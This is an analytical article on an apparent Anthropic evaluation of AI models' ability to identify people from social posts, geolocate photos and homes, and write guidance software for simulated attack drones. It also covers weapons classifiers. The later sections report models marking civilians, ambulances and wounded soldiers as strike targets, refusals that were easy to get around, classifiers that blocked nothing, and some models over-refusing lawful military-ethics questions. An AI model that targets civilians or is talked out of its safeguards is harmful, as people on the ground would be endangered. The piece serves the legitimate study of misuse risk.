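In a test of the "find" step, the models read invented posts from WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. They had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person, then sort the people into targets of interest, close associates and bystanders. The 200 tasks were about fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. A model lost marks for linking accounts of different people and for missing real links.

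Mythos Preview did best at both linking accounts and sorting people. Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models on the easy and medium account-linking tasks, but fell behind when the posts contained more noise and the people hid their identities more carefully. It matched Opus 5 and Mythos 5 at sorting people.

The models' speed may matter more than these differences. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

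Two further tests covered the "fix" step. In one, the models estimated where 6,000 Flickr photographs were taken, using only the visible content of the images. In the other, they estimated where each of 1,697 Twitter users lived, using a week of the user's old posts and a restricted search tool.

| Model | Photographs: median error | Photographs placed within 1 km | Homes: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
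| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

For comparison, the top 0.01 per cent of players of GeoGuessr, a game about locating street scenes, have a median error of 151 km. The comparison is rough, because the players saw different pictures and could look around the scene.

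None of these results is accurate enough to aim a weapon. An error of 20 km can put someone in the wrong town, and even the best model placed fewer than a quarter of the photographs within a kilometre. Anthropic accepts that the tests resemble picking out people in a large city for further surveillance, not locating a target on a battlefield within minutes. At least one model placed 135 of the Twitter users within a kilometre of home, but 95 of those users had made the task easy by naming such things as a street or a student hall.

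### Simulated drone flight

For the "engage" step, each model wrote flight software for a small simulated quadcopter. The model launched the drone, received the kind of data an engineer would get from a test flight, revised the software and tried again. It had 12 launches per trial, or 15 when the task was to drop a payload. Wind and starting positions changed from launch to launch, but every model faced the same set of variations.

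The guidance test simulated the moment when a Ukrainian operator hands control to the drone's software. The drone started 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle already marked as the target and had 90 seconds to hit it. In the payload test, the drone had to find the target itself and drop weights within five metres of it, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade.

| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
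|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, high-visibility vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit a vehicle in drab colours | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hit the vehicle, average of all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Drop within 5 m of a still target | Nearly 100% | 92% | Nearly 100% | 83% | 92% |
| Drop within 5 m of a moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |
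| Drop within 5 m of a weaving target in gusts | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, taking evasive action or surrounded by decoys. Camouflage gave less protection in the payload test, where Mythos Preview got within five metres of a camouflaged, zigzagging car on 53 per cent of flights and Opus 5 on 44 per cent.

A third test involved flying to a destination while satellite navigation failed or gave false positions. With an accurate signal, every model except Sonnet 5 usually stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal disappeared, Opus 5 typically finished 15 to 20 metres away, while Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 metres away. A slowly drifting false signal misled every model.

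Each percentage in the guidance test comes from five trials of 12 launches, so Kimi K3's 15 per cent is about nine hits out of 60. Small gaps between models therefore mean little, but the gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too large to put down to the small sample.

### Which results are too high and which too low

Some features of the tests made the models' results look better. The simulated scenery is much simpler than a real road, so software that works there might lose its target among real shadows and dust. The models also had the vehicle's approximate speed in advance. In the intelligence tests, the invented posts used repetitive phrasing, and Anthropic had removed photographs whose location nobody could identify.

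Other features of the tests lower the scores. The models worked without internet access, ready-made solutions or a person to spot their mistakes. They had one modest camera and had to track the vehicle themselves, though some real drones have a separate module for that. Camouflage is also easier to achieve in a simulation. The guidance scores include every launch, even early failures, so they probably understate how well the finished software performed.

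Anthropic calls its drone results "a floor rather than a ceiling". That is reasonable for the software a competent team could write with a model, but less so for the whole weapon, because a simulated drone doesn't have hardware faults such as loose wires. *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes the reporter Matt Smith's attempt to build one with advice from hosted chatbots. Smith, who had no engineering background, needed only a day to get a small computer to recognise and follow a moving object, but building the aircraft took months. On its first autonomous flight, it climbed hundreds of feet, followed its route and crashed near its launch site.

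An experienced team would have avoided some of Smith's mistakes, so the missing hardware probably matters less for the rocket engineers in Yemen than for a beginner. Nobody has measured how much either gains from using a model. Measuring this would require comparing what similar teams build with and without one. A team that already has working guidance software might gain little from a model that can write such software.

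Anthropic's interests are also a reason for some caution. The company sells closed models and has accused Moonshot of copying them, as The Next Web reports. The study recommends that democracies protect their lead in chips. It reports that Chinese open-weight models are dangerous, which supports Anthropic's case for controls, and that they are worse than Claude, which helps its sales. It gives no results for OpenAI's or Google's models.

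Some outside evidence supports the gap. On Google's *Android Bench 2.0*, a test of ordinary app programming, Kimi K3 scored 12.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32.7. Google competes with both developers. But the margins of error overlap slightly, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the model in the drone tests.

Some evidence also comes from a real drone. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, in which the firm Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers on five parts of a surveillance job: finding a particular person in an office and following them. Andon Labs consulted Anthropic on the design but ran the tests itself and did not give Anthropic access to them. The models had to match software that Andon's staff had written with help from coding agents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it on four of the five parts in at least one of ten runs, but on only three on average.

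When Andon Labs put Fable 5's software on a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the staff's version did. It also flew the drone into a wall that it mistook for a doorway. Skill at tracking in simulation carried over to a real aircraft, but another weakness was enough to spoil the mission. Holder's *DroneBench*, a separate test with a similar name, found that recent models succeed more than half the time on four drone-control programming tasks.

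### What a banned user loses by moving to Kimi K3

If Anthropic banned an engineer who had been using Opus 5 to identify people online and write drone software, the engineer could switch to Kimi K3. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so running it requires expensive hardware.

The ban would hardly affect the engineer's intelligence work, except against people who hide their identities well. Kimi K3 is about as good as the model the engineer would lose at sorting people and at linking the accounts of anyone who isn't careful. It would place one or two fewer photographs in a hundred within a kilometre of the right spot. Its typical error in locating users' homes is about 5 km larger, which makes little difference to someone who needs an address.

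The loss is much greater in drone guidance. The engineer loses about four in five hits on a parked vehicle and nearly all hits on a moving one. The engineer can still drop a payload on a stationary target, but loses nearly a third of the successful drops on a moving one, and almost all of them in gusty wind. Without satellite navigation, software that could finish within 20 metres of its destination now misses by more than 100 metres.

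These losses apply only to the remaining work, so an early ban is much more effective than a late one. The engineer may also find it easier to have Kimi K3 adapt Opus 5's code than to have it write new code, though Anthropic did not test this.

The effect of a ban also depends on which model the user was banned from. An engineer who had been using Sonnet 5 would do better on most of these tasks after moving to Kimi K3. The engineer would then lose little more than a convenient service, though the ban would still stop Anthropic from contributing to the weapon.

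The ban remains useful only until an open-weight model is good enough for the project, which can happen well before open models catch up with the best hosted ones, since those keep improving too. If an open model took a year to reach Opus 5's present guidance scores, the ban could delay that part of the work by up to a year. The ban already causes almost no delay in linking the accounts of careless people.

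Anthropic expects the gap to close but gives no date. On Drone-Bench, the leading models' average results took about six months to match their earlier best runs. That hints at how quickly the gap might close, but it reflects progress among the leading models, not how far open ones lag behind. Moonshot had released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by mid-November, but Anthropic does not appear to have published drone scores for it.

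### The weapons classifiers and their errors

According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, the company's new weapons classifiers also cover powerful explosives, and the company expects them to make mistakes. Software that drops a life jacket to a swimmer has to solve much the same problem as software that drops a grenade, so a classifier strict enough to stop a bomber who doesn't mention the payload will also block rescue teams.

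Anthropic has done better with a narrower subject. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a classifier it built with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons caught 94.8 per cent of nuclear-weapons queries in tests and flagged no harmless ones. Few customers have an everyday reason to ask how to build a nuclear bomb, whereas many write software for cameras, drones and robots.

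When innocent requests far outnumber weapons requests, even a classifier with a low error rate will flag mostly innocent ones. If 100 of a million requests about drone software were for weapons, a classifier that caught 95 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would flag 95 weapons requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so more than 99 per cent of the flagged requests would be innocent. These figures are invented, and Anthropic does not appear to have published real ones for these classifiers. Using the flags to choose accounts for review would do less harm to innocent users than blocking every flagged request, but would let weapons work continue for longer.

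Anthropic accepted a great many such errors in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model, because misuse could be catastrophic. Doing the same for drone software would be harder to justify, because it would affect a lot of ordinary programming and one armed drone cannot do as much damage as an epidemic.

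Trained refusals have the same problem. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, most of them small or fairly old, on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. A typical question was when an attack may go ahead if it is likely to kill civilians. The best models answered 95.4 per cent correctly and the weakest 81.1 per cent. No model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions, but some refused lawful ones, apparently because they contained terms such as "engage" or "hostile intent". The refusal rate was low partly because the researchers had checked the questions to keep violence out of them.

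A later test found mostly the opposite error. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 17 November, asked models to mark military targets in drone and satellite pictures, and to report people to a system that then struck them. The test covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). The models rarely refused, and their refusals were easy to get around. They often marked civilians, ambulances and wounded or surrendering soldiers as targets in the drone pictures, most of which were computer-generated. In real satellite pictures of Minab, many models marked the school that US missiles had hit in February.

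Wilkins (2026), in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 marked at least one target 71 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 36 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 6 per cent. These figures measure willingness more than skill. Vals AI did not specifically assess accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in real military systems. It also did not ask the models to order a strike, which it says they typically refuse to do. They seem to become reluctant at the "engage" step, after they have supplied the target.

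Two months after Anthropic announced new classifiers, no classifier blocked any of Vals AI's requests. Anthropic probably built them to recognise people developing weapons, which would put a request to draw boxes around soldiers in a photograph outside their scope. It is also possible, but less likely, that the classifiers missed requests they were meant to catch.
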